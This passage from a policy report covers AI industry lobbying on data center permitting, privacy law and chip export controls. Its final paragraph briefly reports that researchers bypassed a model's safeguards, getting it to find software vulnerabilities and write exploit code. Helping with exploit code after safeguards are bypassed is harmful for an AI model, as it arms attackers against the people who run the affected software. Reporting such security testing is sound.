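
The act also requires utilities to separately report the electricity they sell to data centers, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). The November text has a section on collecting data from "computational load entities". The Sierra Club, an environmental group, had made this kind of transparency a lobbying priority.

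### Who lobbied

Cama (2026), in *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge*, describes a review of federal lobbying reports for the second quarter of 2026. More than 200 companies, associations and advocacy groups lobbied on data centers, up from fewer than 100 a year earlier. About three dozen, including Google, Meta and the Edison Electric Institute, lobbied on the Ratepayer Protection Act. More than 20 lobbied on executive actions such as the pledge and FERC's proposals.

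Those counts include the industry's opponents and groups that wanted a share of its business. Utilities were among the most active. Pacific Gas and Electric spent $3.5 million on all its federal lobbying in the quarter, and Southern Company spent $3.2 million. Together they spent more than the $4.42 million that Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia reported for the same quarter. Real estate developers, unions and electric cooperatives lobbied too. Food & Water Watch, which wants a national halt to construction, reported spending less than $5,000.

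Developers played a smaller part in the permitting act than its benefits to them might suggest. Congress had argued about permitting for decades, and the House passed its own bill in December 2025. In January 2026 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, the Rhode Island Democrat negotiating the Senate deal, complained that AI companies had barely taken part and urged them to tell Trump that they needed electricity from every source, including wind. McNeill replied that permitting was already the Data Center Coalition's "No. 1 policy priority", but declined to describe the coalition's contacts with the administration.

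The other supporters had their own reasons. Oil and gas companies wanted pipelines and export terminals, and King and colleagues projected that the bill would raise exports of liquefied natural gas by 8 to 15 percent. Clean power companies wanted transmission lines and permits that a hostile president could not cancel. King and colleagues projected that the bill would add between 17 and 249 gigawatts of clean capacity by 2040, a wide range that mostly reflects uncertainty about future costs. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, joined industry groups in supporting the bill, which is likely to create construction work whatever the energy source.

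The votes suggest which of these interests mattered most. Republicans needed Democratic votes in both chambers. In the Senate, 15 Democrats voted for the bill, and the other 47 supporters were too few to end debate. In the House, 46 Democrats supported it (Blum, 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*), and the other 203 votes were ten short of a majority. The Democratic sponsors promoted the act as a way to build clean power and make data centers pay, and Evergreen Action's *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026) defended it to other climate advocates on similar grounds. An appeal on behalf of AI companies would probably have lost votes so soon after an election in which Democrats had campaigned against data centers.

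AI still helped the bill. Growing demand from data centers made the shortage of power lines urgent, and House Speaker Mike Johnson cited competition with China when he supported the bill. But the AI industry had little visible influence on the parts that concern it specifically. The November text has three sections aimed at data centers. Two, on costs and data collection, impose burdens on them, and the third creates a program that gives local governments technical advice. None of the section titles mentions AI safety or state AI laws. Democrats used their votes to obtain energy provisions, and Congress did not impose binding duties on AI developers' models in exchange for easier access to electricity.

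Environmental groups mostly opposed the act, as did the NAACP. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said some of the changes to NEPA went "way too far". The sponsors and Republican leaders pushed for a vote before January, when Democrats would take control of the House. Blum reports that a similar bill would be less likely to pass after that.

Trump and the Democratic sponsors already disagree about how to use the law. In *Trump signs permitting bill into law*, Portuondo (2026) reports that the administration expects it to unlock $1.5 trillion in energy investment, while Whitehouse wants that investment to go to renewable power. Developers can benefit either way, although the administration will be more helpful to those that want gas plants than to those that want wind farms.

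### Local opposition

Towns and counties control zoning, so a federal permit does not give a developer permission to build on a particular piece of land. No section title in the November text mentions zoning. Residents object to data centers over electricity bills, water supplies and noise. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, estimated that opponents had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025. That total includes delayed projects that may still go ahead.

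Polls found the public skeptical before the 2026 campaign began. In a September 2025 survey by the energy news site Heatmap, 44 percent of Americans said they would welcome a data center near their home. General support for AI companies' investment would tell a developer little about a particular site, because the people who live closest to it have the most reason to oppose it.

Opposition to data centers grew in 2026. Opponents held a nationwide protest on July 18, and by the end of that month New York had enacted the first state moratorium on large data centers. Texas also paused new grid approvals. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium. PYMNTS reports that the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee unexpectedly called for one during the July debate on the Ratepayer Protection Act. Party leaders had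 not endorsed a national moratorium, and Cama credits the industry's lobbying with at least helping to keep it from advancing.

The committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, who wants companies to build data centers, told Cama that builders were partly to blame for the backlash because they had not been good at explaining a project's value to the communities around it. Data centers then became an issue in races and ballot measures across the country in November, according to Edwards.

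The new law may help developers less with local governments than with federal agencies. On December 1, the day the House approved the act, Monticello, Minnesota, postponed a vote on a very large data center, according to MPR News.

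## Data privacy

In 2026, Congress passed a permitting law for developers but no privacy law. A privacy bill from House Republicans stalled in committee despite support from business groups. The evidence that AI developers shaped privacy policy is weaker than the evidence on copyright or energy. The best evidence comes from Europe, where anyone can compare the companies' written requests with the text of a proposed law.

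### Training data, chats and transfers

A developer that copies much of the public web also copies personal data, such as home addresses, forum posts about illnesses and old news reports of arrests. Most US state privacy laws exempt publicly available information, but the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using personal data even if it is public. Developers cannot get consent from everyone named on the web, so they rely on "legitimate interest", which lets a company use personal data without consent if it needs the data for a lawful purpose and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh that purpose. In a non-binding opinion in December 2024, EU data protection regulators accepted that this could justify AI training in some cases. The GDPR has stricter rules for data about health, sexuality, religion and politics.

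People can also ask a company to correct or delete their data. A developer can remove a record from a dataset but cannot easily remove what a trained model has learned from it. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, 2026) cites a Microsoft chatbot that falsely accused a journalist of child abuse after he had written about court cases on the subject.

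Users tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles. OpenAI and Anthropic train on consumers' chats unless the user opts out, but by default they don't train on business customers' data. Anthropic adopted its opt-out policy for consumers in 2025, when it also extended how long it keeps chats from 30 days to up to five years for users who allow training. Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to target advertising since December 2025, though not in the EU. In American states without a privacy law, the main limit on these practices is the company's own privacy policy, which the Federal Trade Commission can enforce.

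The GDPR also lets companies send personal data abroad only if it stays protected to a comparable standard. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending Facebook users' data to the United States without enough protection. The same rule applies to a developer that stores Europeans' chats on American servers. A 2023 agreement between the EU and the United States gives companies a legal way to make these transfers, but the EU's highest court struck down the two earlier agreements. The United States has its own limits, including a Justice Department rule that since April 2025 has restricted transfers of Americans' sensitive data in bulk to China, Russia and several other countries.

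### The SECURE Data Act

Representative John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced the SECURE Data Act in April 2026. Joyce led a working group that, according to National Law Review, received more than 250 written responses and met with more than 170 organizations. The bill would let people correct and delete their data and opt out of its sale, of targeted advertising, and of profiling for decisions with legal effects. Companies would need consent to use sensitive data.

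The bill favored business on the two questions that have divided Congress for years. It would override any state law that "relates to" its provisions (Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, *SECURE Data Act*, 2026). It would leave enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general, so individuals could not sue under it. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that 22 states had privacy laws by June. Frank Pallone, the committee's top Democrat, warned that Californians would lose the ability to delete their data from all data brokers in one step.

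"Relates to" is a broad phrase. It would probably cover state rules on automated decisions, because the bill itself regulates profiling. A court would have to interpret the phrase much more broadly to cover California's Senate Bill 53, which concerns catastrophic accidents.

Business groups had asked for most of this. IAPP's *Federal privacy law analysis of comments to the House Privacy Working Group* (2025) covers 45 public comments, of which 35 supported a federal law that would override state laws and only about six supported private lawsuits. These comments reflect the views of those who write to Congress, and they are less than a fifth of the responses the group received. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce proposed letting companies collect data that is "adequate, relevant and reasonably necessary" for a purpose they disclose, and the bill uses the same phrase. The phrase was already in the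 laws of Colorado, Kentucky and Texas, so Joyce's group could have taken it from there instead of from the Chamber.

The Chamber also wanted the privacy law to override state AI laws. This proposal is the closest link between privacy lobbying and safety regulation in the American record, but the industry was not united behind it. Only a fifth of the commenters supported it, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked Congress not to put any AI-specific rules in the law.

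Democrats said the bill favored the companies. One complained that it would preempt consumer protections "at the behest of Big Tech", according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP*. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports called the bill a retreat from the bipartisan bills of 2022 and 2024 (Biometric Update's *US lawmakers push national data privacy rules amid state preemption concerns*). Two Republicans on the committee also had doubts about how consent would work, including Kat Cammack of Florida, who wanted companies to get people's agreement before sharing their data.

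The House referred the bill to two committees and had taken no further formal action by the end of August, according to LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026). In *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026), IAPP's Washington director, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, called the chance of a comprehensive law that year "vanishingly small". The bill lapses on January 3, 2027, and Democrats, who object to both of its main features, will then control the House.

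Both earlier bills had support from both parties, but neither got a vote of the full House, partly because legislators from California and other states refused to give up their states' privacy laws. Meanwhile, Quinlan reports that Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama have passed laws that take effect in 2027, and that Vermont's broader law takes effect in 2028. Developers therefore face more state privacy laws than they did when the working group started.

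### What each developer has reported

No frontier developer testified at the June hearing, but Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, did. IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026) quotes her argument that companies should protect consumers' data "no matter where they live". That argument favors a national law but doesn't commit her members to this bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act* endorsed the bill outright.

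Microsoft, Google and Meta have each called for a national privacy law for years. In March 2025, Google told the White House that such a law should exempt publicly available information so that privacy rules would not impede AI training. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not appear to have taken a public position on the SECURE Data Act.

The companies' lobbying reports show a similar divide, as their businesses would suggest. Privacy is a major subject for Meta. OpenAI gave it a single word in its report for the second quarter of 2026, and Anthropic did not list it as a subject in either of its first two reports that year. Axios did not include it among the topics it named for OpenAI in the first quarter.

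But companies can also report lobbying on privacy under another topic. In June 2026 House negotiators agreed to put privacy and data broker provisions into a children's online safety bill, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft all reported lobbying on children's online safety, and any of them could have discussed those provisions.

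Anthropic lobbyist Jared Powell used to work for Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who co-wrote the 2024 privacy bill, but Anthropic's reports do not show Powell lobbying on privacy.

### A right to sue over training

The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act takes the opposite approach to the SECURE Data Act. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced it in the Senate in July 2025. Under the text published by the U.S. Congress, anyone who collects, uses, sells or otherwise exploits a person's covered data without "express, prior consent" would be liable to that person. Covered data includes copyrighted works as well as personal data, so the bill would also settle much of the fair use dispute against developers.

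A winning plaintiff would receive the greatest of actual damages, three times the profits from the misuse, or $1,000. The plaintiff could also receive punitive damages and legal fees, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act*. The $1,000 minimum matters most, because few people could prove that a model's training cost them money. If a court awarded $1,000 to each of 1.5 million people, the developer would owe $1.5 billion, as much as Anthropic paid to settle the book piracy claims. A web-scale dataset contains data on far more than 1.5 million people.

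A developer could avoid this liability only by getting consent first. That would be even harder than licensing copyrighted work, because nobody can consent on behalf of everyone mentioned in a forum.

The bill has not become law. In late November, Giella still listed it among the proposals of a Congress that was about to end. Its failure is weak evidence of developers' influence, because most bills expire at the end of a Congress without anyone lobbying against them. Hawley and Blumenthal can reintroduce it in January, and it may be more useful as a bargaining position in talks on preemption than as a bill.

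### OpenAI's call for confidential chats

OpenAI asked for stronger privacy protection in a dispute over evidence in the New York Times lawsuit against it. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who was handling evidence in the case, ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The newspaper had argued that people who used ChatGPT to read its articles might delete those chats, which could contain evidence of infringement. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days. The order overrode that policy for free and paid consumer accounts but did not cover the Enterprise and Edu products.

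OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its commitments to people who had nothing to do with the case. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The order stopped applying to new chats in late September, after the two sides reached an agreement. The dispute then moved to chats OpenAI already held. In November 2025 Wang told the company to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed. OpenAI had proposed a sample of that size when the newspaper wanted 120 million, but it now wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats. Stein ruled against OpenAI again in January 2026.

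OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the first order by calling for an "AI privilege", like the confidentiality of conversations with a doctor or lawyer. In a September 2025 blog post, he wrote that the company was advocating for this protection with policymakers. The single word "privacy" in OpenAI's later lobbying report could refer to that campaign. Congress has not created such a privilege.

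The argument has merit because people do confide in chatbots, and a user who deletes a chat reasonably expects it to disappear. OpenAI also had its own reason to make the argument, since the chats could show how often ChatGPT reproduced newspaper articles. A privilege would restrict courts, prosecutors and opposing lawyers, but by itself it would still let OpenAI store chats and train on them unless users opted out. A privacy law of the kind Democrats want would restrict all of them.

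Confidentiality could also make safety regulation harder to enforce, since chats are some of the best evidence of how people misuse a model and how it responds. Doctors' and lawyers' duty of confidentiality has exceptions when someone is in danger, and Altman proposed exceptions for threats to life and other serious risks. The effect on enforcement would depend largely on whether the company or an outside authority decided when the exceptions applied.

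### The EU's digital omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's privacy, data and AI laws. The central change for AI developers was a new Article 88c in the GDPR, under which a company "may" process personal data for legitimate interests when it needs the data to develop or operate an AI system. A related clause covered sensitive data that ends up in training sets despite efforts to avoid it. A company would have to remove the data or, if that took disproportionate effort, keep it out of the model's outputs.

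Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, compared the Commission's text with industry papers. They found that almost every technology company and association had lobbied on training data. The Computer & Communications Industry Association asked the EU to confirm legitimate interest as a legal basis for training. DigitalEurope, an association that includes the largest American technology companies, asked for much the same. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also reported that the digital industry's annual lobbying spending in the EU had risen from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million.

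The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) counts seven of eight major changes as matching the companies' positions. DigitalEurope wanted the law to say that pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces a person's name, is not personal data for a recipient who cannot reasonably identify anyone. The Commission proposed almost exactly that, but the EU's highest court had ruled along similar lines in September 2025, which gave the Commission a reason to act without any lobbying. The match on requests for personal data is looser. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse requests that required "disproportionate effort", while the Commission proposed letting them refuse requests that abused the right of access for other purposes. On automated decisions, the two groups themselves concluded that insurers had mattered more than technology companies.

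The comparison quotes Google, Microsoft and Meta but gives no position from OpenAI or Anthropic. noyb's *AI* (2026) names both, along with Google, Meta and SpaceX, as beneficiaries. A company can benefit from a rule that others lobbied for, so this is not evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic asked for it.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl counted 38 meetings between Meta and members of three right-wing groups in the European Parliament since the 2024 elections, compared with one meeting with a far-right member in the previous term. Those groups gained seats in 2024, which would have given any lobbyist more reason to meet them. In the week of December 8, 2025, Meta met with four such members, and most of the meeting records mention the omnibus.

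### What the member states changed

The member states agreed on their version of the Digital Omnibus in the Council on October 21, 2026, and *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026) presents it as a simplification. They kept the AI clause, renumbered as Article 88bis, but rejected the new definition of personal data (White, 2026, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). European data protection regulators had opposed that definition in a joint opinion.

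| Subject | What industry asked for | Commission proposal, 2025 | Status on December 5, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI training on personal data | Confirm legitimate interest as a legal basis | Confirmed | Council agrees, Parliament undecided |
| Definition of personal data | Exclude some pseudonymised data | Excluded | Council rejects the change, Parliament undecided |
| Sensitive data in AI training | Relax the limits | Relaxed, with a duty to remove the data where practical | Council agrees, with added safeguards |
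| Cookies | More uses without consent | More uses, plus a single privacy choice in the browser | Council accepts more uses, rejects the browser choice |
| AI Act duties for high-risk systems | Delay until at least a year after standards or guidance exist | Delay of almost a year and a half | Delay in force since July 2026 |

Privacy groups consider the AI clause the worst part. Max Schrems, the Austrian activist who founded noyb, called it "nothing but a digital expropriation of Europeans". Noyb argues that the clause would automatically put AI companies' interests ahead of people's, even when those people have never used the companies' products or typed the chats decades ago. The Council added references to people's right to object and to companies' duty to put safeguards in place, but noyb points out that both already apply.

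*Daten-Omnibus* (2026), from the German technology site KIberblick, takes a calmer view. It says that developers often rely on legitimate interest today and that the clause would write this disputed practice into law. Which view is right depends on whether the clause keeps the existing balancing test. Its reference to Article 6 of the GDPR suggests that it does, since the test is part of that article. If so, noyb overstates the effect, although developers would still have a stronger legal position than they have now. The right to object also offers little protection to people who do not know that a company holds their data.

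Business groups did not get all they wanted either. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' federation, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council had backed away from simplification. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, while noyb lists Germany as a supporter of the AI clause. Both accounts can be right, because the German objections Rudl describes concern cookies and the lack of a prior impact assessment.

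The Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, and only then can it negotiate a final text with the Council. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found the Parliament's political groups still far apart in October. Members on the left may also be influenced by a European Trade Union Institute study, which concluded that the package would weaken workers' rights over their data (Turki, 2026, *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*). Uber drivers have used those rights to defend themselves against the company.

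The Commission's changes to the AI Act became law much faster, eight months after it proposed them. The original deadline probably helped, because legislators had to act before August 2026, when the duties on high-risk AI, used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and education, were due to begin. Meta had asked the EU to pause the whole act, but the Commission did not propose to postpone the separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. Those duties had applied since August 2025 and require the makers of the most capable models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents.

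## Export rules for chips and models

Export controls divide the AI industry more sharply than copyright, energy or privacy. Nvidia, which supplies most of the industry's chips, wants to sell to China, while Anthropic, which uses Nvidia's chips, wants the government to block those sales. In June 2026 the government used export-control law against Anthropic, which switched off its two newest models for all customers for more than two weeks.

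### How a US export control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export control system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology. Whether a company needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the customer and the intended use. BIS reviews each application under a stated policy, such as a "presumption of denial", which means it will almost always refuse, or "case-by-case review", which means it may approve. BIS can therefore loosen a control by changing the review policy, without taking anything off the list.

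BIS classifies chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a license for export to China. Chips with a lower TPP can also need one if they have enough performance for their area. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers with a TPP of 2,368, just under a lower cutoff of 2,400.

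BIS can act quickly. It can issue an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public comments on it, or send a single company an "is informed" letter to notify the company that it now needs a license.

Chips suit this system because they are physical objects. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where officials can track items, for example by serial number. A model is harder to control because customers usually reach it over the internet and never receive a copy. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes several things the government might try to control. The weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, fit export law best, because anyone with enough computing power can run a stolen copy. But weights normally stay on the developer's servers, so controlling them would mostly affect the developer's own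 foreign employees. The government could also target dangerous outputs, such as code for a cyberattack, or all foreign access to the running model. Controlling all foreign access would restrict foreign customers the most, but it has the weakest legal basis.

### From the diffusion rule to the H200

In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to control exports of both chips and model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sorted the world into three groups. Close allies could buy chips fairly freely, and most other countries faced caps. About 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, could buy almost none. A company in the middle group could import up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) a year without a license, which the White House equated to about 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues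 Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The rule also put model weights on the control list for the first time. It covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same scale California later chose for Senate Bill 53, except those whose weights anyone can download.

In May 2025, after protests from industry and US allies, President Trump's administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally remove most of the rule until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For 18 months exporters had to guess which parts still applied. One open question was whether selling chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Singapore required a license. BIS settled it on May 31, 2026, with guidance that such sales had required one since November 2023, according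 to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

The administration changed its policy on chip sales to China several times. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its H20 chip there, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the administration said it would grant licenses, and in August it arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. Chinese officials then discouraged their companies from buying the chip.

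In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 in China if the government received 25 percent. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times the H20's. The following month BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips, provided they were already on sale in the United States. Nine months before the revision, the administration had blocked sales of the H20.

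### The November 2026 rule

A Chinese company doesn't need to import chips if it can rent them in Malaysia. A BIS rule aimed at this gap took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 H100-class chips. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS adds together data centers that operate as a linked whole, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer across several sites. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license.

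The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It largely exempts companies with US headquarters that buy chips for their own use there, though the exporter must report those transactions. So Microsoft or Google can still equip a data center in Malaysia, but may have to turn away a large Chinese tenant.

Days before BIS issued the rule, Huang resigned after reports of an affair with a business associate at Megaspeed, a company that had bought Nvidia chips. The associate reportedly helped broker $12 billion in deals, and some of the chips may have gone to China (Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Nvidia had reinstated Huang by November 30, when it announced expanded export control and national security programs (Dille (2026), in *Nvidia announces expanded export control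 and national security programs*).

BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Anthropic had lobbied the Treasury that spring, but no public record shows that the two discussed remote access, and the Megaspeed affair is a simpler explanation for the timing.

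### Bills in Congress

Congress may now go further than the administration wants. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach three export bills to the annual defense bill, and that on December 3 Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed. Scott had not previously signaled support, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). Huang appeared before Scott's committee, also on December 3.

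| Measure | What it does | Status on December 5, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H200 licensing policy | Allows case-by-case approval of sales to China | In force since January 2026 |
| Remote access rule | Requires licenses for chips in data centers that serve Chinese companies on a large scale | In force, with comments open until January 19, 2027 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bars sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | Headed for the defense bill |
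| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to verify where exported chips are | Headed for the defense bill |
| MATCH Act | Presses allies to match US limits on chipmaking equipment | Headed for the defense bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extends export law to foreign remote access | Passed the House in January 2026 |
| GAIN AI Act | Gives US buyers first call on advanced chips | Dropped from the 2025 defense bill |

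The AI OVERWATCH Act would cost Nvidia less than its supporters' language suggests. BIS's January policy already does not allow the sale to China of Blackwell chips, which are one generation ahead of the H200, and the bill would mainly stop the president from changing that. According to Faisal, the bill would leave the H200 policy in place. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the government needed no further limits on older Nvidia chips, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

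The Chip Security Act led to a dispute over whether its requirements are technically feasible. Exporters could satisfy the bill through inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip itself. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, and Foster said its staff never put this in writing. If Foster's account is right, Nvidia let its association raise an objection that its own staff did not share.

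The GAIN AI Act had a more commercial purpose. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wanted chipmakers to fill American orders before selling advanced chips to China. The Senate included the act in its version of the 2025 defense bill, but negotiators left it out of the final text in December, just before Trump announced the H200 decision.

### Anthropic against Nvidia

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a January 2025 essay that frontier models would soon need millions of chips, and that export controls would largely decide whether China could match the United States. In April 2025 the company publicly supported the diffusion rule, but asked the government to lower the number of chips that companies in the middle group could buy without a license and to give BIS more money for enforcement. It cited smugglers who had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and beside live lobsters.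 Nvidia accused American firms of telling "tall tales" instead of competing.

Nvidia argues that the controls hurt the United States instead of helping it. Huang said in May 2025 that the company's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years, and called the policy a failure. In Nvidia's view, the controls leave it with less money for research, lead Chinese engineers to learn to work with Huawei's chips, and give Huawei the customers it needs to improve them. If developers in other countries then adopt those chips, the United States could lose influence over the technology altogether.

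Whether export controls help Huawei, as Nvidia argues, depends largely on what limits China's chip production. If Huawei's manufacturers cannot meet existing demand, Nvidia's H200 sales in China add to the country's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales. If they have spare capacity, Nvidia's sales would take income from Huawei. Beijing has steered Chinese companies away from Nvidia's H20, which is evidence against Nvidia's argument because a government that does this will protect Huawei's market with or without US controls. The argument is stronger outside China, where customers who cannot get American chips may buy Chinese ones.

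The security case for controls does not depend on Huawei, because armed forces and intelligence agencies can use the same chips for code-breaking, surveillance and weapons design. BIS based its 2023 rule on China's military modernization. Reports about Megaspeed suggest that some chips still get past the controls. Such evasion is a reason for better enforcement, but it also reduces the benefit Americans get in return for the lost sales.

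Both companies have money at stake. Nvidia wants the Chinese market back. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China might go to American customers instead. But Anthropic also gave up revenue in September 2025 when it stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership. Despite their disagreement, Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy computing capacity that runs on Nvidia's chips.

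### OpenAI, Microsoft and Google

The other large developers take positions between those of Anthropic and Nvidia. In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House proposals to keep the diffusion rule's three groups of countries but change their purpose. Countries that committed to "democratic AI" would get easier access to American technology, China would get none, and the government would discourage allies from using Huawei's chips. This plan would use export policy to win customers as well as to deny chips to a rival, which suited OpenAI because it hoped to build data centers for foreign governments.

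Microsoft objected to the caps. In a February 2025 blog post, its president, Brad Smith, urged the administration to remove the limits on countries such as India, Switzerland and Israel, which might otherwise turn to Chinese suppliers. He also urged it to keep the rule's security standards for data centers, which would be easier for Microsoft to meet than for a small competitor.

In March 2025, Google told the White House that it supported the rule's national security goals but that the rule placed "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers. Google designs its own AI chips and rents them out through its cloud, so the caps would have directly limited its foreign sales.

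Microsoft took a different side on the GAIN AI Act. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill, as did Anthropic, while Nvidia opposed it. The bill would have left the cloud companies free to build abroad and given them priority over Chinese customers for chips. Both of Microsoft's positions suit a large chip buyer that also operates data centers abroad, but Microsoft did not consistently side with either Anthropic or Nvidia.

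### The program to promote exports

The administration also wants American companies to sell more AI abroad. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to create an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies can propose "full-stack" packages that combine chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security and applications for a particular country or region. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help, but the companies must still obtain any export licenses they need.

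This program is the part of export policy most likely to unite the industry, because a complete package needs both a chipmaker and a model developer. Four months before the order, OpenAI proposed much the same policy, urging the government to promote American AI systems to friendly countries. Microsoft's argument that such customers would otherwise turn to China also supports the program. As with fair use, though, the administration probably needed little persuading.

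### Copying through model outputs

Chip controls do little to prevent distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

American developers had raised the matter first. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It asked other developers, cloud providers and policymakers for a coordinated response, and said the findings were a further reason to restrict chip exports, since distillation on that scale also takes computing power. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek to the House committee on China that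 month. The agencies adopted a complaint that the companies had been making for at least seven months. The companies' data was probably among the best evidence available, but they had a commercial interest in the conclusion.

Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that one unnamed US official considered it the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several. If distillation is the main reason, limits on accounts and access would do more than limits on chips.

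Developers may find those limits awkward, because they told the White House that they should be free to train on other people's published work and now want to stop competitors from training on their models' outputs. The cases differ, since a Chinese company that opens thousands of false accounts breaks a contract and uses deception. But a ban on training from a model's outputs, however they were obtained, would be hard to reconcile with the developers' position on copyright.

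### The June 2026 suspension

Axios described Anthropic's models as "going dark" in June after the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company. Only two models went dark, and the government was concerned about a security flaw, not a sale to a foreign company.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defense. Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

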